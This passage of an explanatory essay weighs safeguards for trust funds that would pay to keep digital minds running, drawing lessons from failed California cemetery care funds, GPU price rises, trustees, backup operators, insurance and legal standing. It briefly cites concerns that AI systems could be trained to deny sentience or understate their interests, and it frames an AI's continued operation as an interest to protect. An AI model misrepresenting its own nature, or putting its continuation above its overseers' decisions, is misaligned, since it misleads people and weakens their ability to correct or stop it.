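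Chip prices can also rise for a while. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 chips and 35 percent for the older H100 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. These figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has a stake in the subject because it invests in AI. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* also reports an increase, with a workstation chip that cost about $8,565 in March 2025 now listed at $16,000. The research firm TrendForce expects memory chips to stay scarce through 2027.

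If the mind's whole bill rose by 35 percent and stayed on its new course, the $110,000 fund would last about ten years at full speed instead of 15. A shortage of a year or two is weak evidence about the next half-century, and the long-run trend is probably the better guide. Founders can reasonably expect costs to fall, but that isn't a good reason to deposit less, because a fund has to survive the shortage to benefit from the trend.

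#### The beneficiary can watch the fund

Unlike the dead, a running mind can notice missing computing time, but it might notice too late. Cemeteries kept mowing for years after someone had taken the principal, because sales revenue paid the bills. An operator of digital minds could likewise pay its bills with new customers' fees, and the minds would see nothing wrong until the operator collapsed.

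The mind would therefore need statements directly from the trustee. It could then check its account every day, and so watch it more closely than any plot owner or regulator would.

A digital mind would also have to be willing to complain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers could train AI systems to prefer servitude, to disagree with the idea of digital rights or to deny that they are sentient. *Futures with Digital Minds* adds that a mind could pick up such beliefs from earlier generations of models, so it might play down its interests even if its developer never intended that. Someone would then have to act on the complaint. Families at Mount Tamalpais could see the damage and speak for themselves, but the grounds were still neglected in 2026.

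#### A mind can move

The strongest of these objections is that a digital mind can be moved to another operator, with a copy running in a new data centre the same day. This matters because most of California's recent trouble came from cemeteries that had both money and land, but nobody who could lawfully spend the money on the land.

Besides a copy of the mind, the new operator needs the right to run it, suitable software and access to the fund. Creditors of a bankrupt company might claim that right, and a badly written trust could block access to the fund. The mind could then be safe on a disk while its money sat in a bank, much like Mount Tamalpais and its fund.

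Easy transfer also helps dishonest operators. Kamphausen and his partner could change who owned their cemeteries on paper, but they couldn't hide the graves from the families. A court might not find a mind that an operator had moved abroad. Easy transfer is therefore an advantage only if someone other than the operator can order the move.

### Testing safeguards against the record

Of the safeguards founders might use, the power to pay any qualified operator has the most direct support. California limited who could receive a care fund's income, and those limits left money unused at abandoned cemeteries. The Bureau's working group discussed a new "cemetery maintenance license" for organisations that would look after the grounds but sell no graves. The California Legislature has since let counties hand the care of abandoned cemeteries to nonprofits.

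A digital-mind trust could avoid the problem with one clause that defines a qualified operator by what it can do. The trustee would have to check each operator's abilities, because unqualified operators could claim to meet a loose definition. The chief executive of Evergreen Ministries testified that he had no background in finance or cemetery maintenance and had never met the cemeteries' trustees.

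Naming a backup operator in advance should also help, but the evidence for this is indirect. None of the failed cemeteries is known to have had one, and several spent years without a willing successor, but there is no group of cemeteries with named backups to compare them with. The backup may itself close or refuse, so a founder would want it to hold a current copy of the mind, have a signed right to run it, and restart it once a year as a test. If computing costs $10,000 a year, a one-day test would use about $27 of it, so most of the expense would be the staff time to set it up.

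Tying deposits to cost would have addressed the most common weakness in California's funds, but only for future sales. The state measured costs in 2017 and does not have to report again until 2029. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the working group wanted studies to follow the Bureau's regular legislative reviews. It also wanted the Bureau to be able to adjust minimum deposits within a range set by law. At that stage, the 2026 bill included neither proposal.

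A founder who pays once and dies can't add money later, so the first deposit needs a margin. At the 130 percent funding level that Alcor's trust requires before its trustees can pay for research, a digital-mind fund would start with $325,000. That is slightly less than the $337,500 needed to cover a permanent 35 percent rise in costs, like the 2026 increase in H100 rents. The larger deposit would not prevent theft, and it would increase the amount that could be stolen.

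The evidence that an independent trustee protects a fund is mixed. LaSalle Bank was independent of Smart and still sent the money where he told it to. A digital mind's trustee would need the power and the duty to refuse the operator's payment requests unless someone else has measured the computing being billed.

An independent trustee also costs money. If it charged 1 percent of assets a year, the fund would need about $333,000 instead of $250,000 to run the mind full-time.

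Putting a government office in charge of the money doesn't guarantee that it's safe either. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Cemetery Chief Took Endowment Funds, State Alleges* reports that California's state auditor accused a former head of the state's cemetery regulator of taking endowment funds. He denied it, and said that the money did not come from a trust fund and that the state was only holding it temporarily.

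The cemetery record gives less support for pooled insurance. Texas has a guaranty fund for prepaid funerals but, as far as its published guidance shows, nothing similar for care funds. An early version of California's SB 777 would have raised the funeral industry's fees by 150 percent and put half of the fee income into grants for abandoned cemeteries, according to OC LAFCO's *Legislative Report July 2025*. Orange County's formation commission opposed the bill because it found no legitimate source of long-term funding in it, according to OC LAFCO's *Legislative Report September 2025*. After the July meeting, the bill's author agreed to turn it into a call for a working group, and the final law did not include the grant plan.

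If 1,000 digital-mind funds held $250,000 each and insured themselves through a shared pool, each would have to pay roughly $1,125 a year, or 11 percent of its budget, to cover four or five separate losses a year. This assumes that 0.45 percent of the funds lose everything in a typical year, the rate at which California's cemeteries have closed. But Smart controlled 31 percent of Michigan's cemetery trust money, and if one thief emptied 31 percent of the digital-mind funds, the pool would owe $77.5 million, or 69 years of premiums. A rise in chip prices could also hurt every fund in the pool at once. Insurance would therefore be reasonable protection against isolated thefts but poor protection against the failure of a large operator, although an insurer would at least have a reason to inspect the operators it covered.

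Legal standing, the right to bring a case in court, would let someone enforce all the other safeguards. Living people with an interest in a cemetery have made a difference in court. Relatives testified about the state of Mount Tamalpais, and a lawyer for a Jewish congregation there told the Vallejo Sun that the congregation had lent its voice to "the interred, who have none". Maryland has widened this right with a law that took effect on 1 October 2026 and allows certain people to sue when an owner proposes to sell a cemetery or change its use (Maryland General Assembly, 2026).

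A digital mind might not need to be a legal person to get similar protection. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* points out that the law protects animals without regarding them as persons. A founder could name a human enforcer with the right to see the accounts and sue the trustee or operator. This would be easier than waiting for legislators to recognise digital minds, and probably more reliable, since an enforcer can still act when the mind is switched off. If the mind has copies, the trust's terms must also specify which of them the enforcer represents. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that it may be hard to decide what counts as one mind when several instances of the same program are running.

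The mind has to be kept running during any lawsuit over its fund, and the Mount Tamalpais case took almost three years from accusation to judgment. To cover that time, a founder could keep about $30,000 in a separate account, enough to run the mind for three years at today's cost. The operator couldn't touch the account, but the enforcer could release the money.
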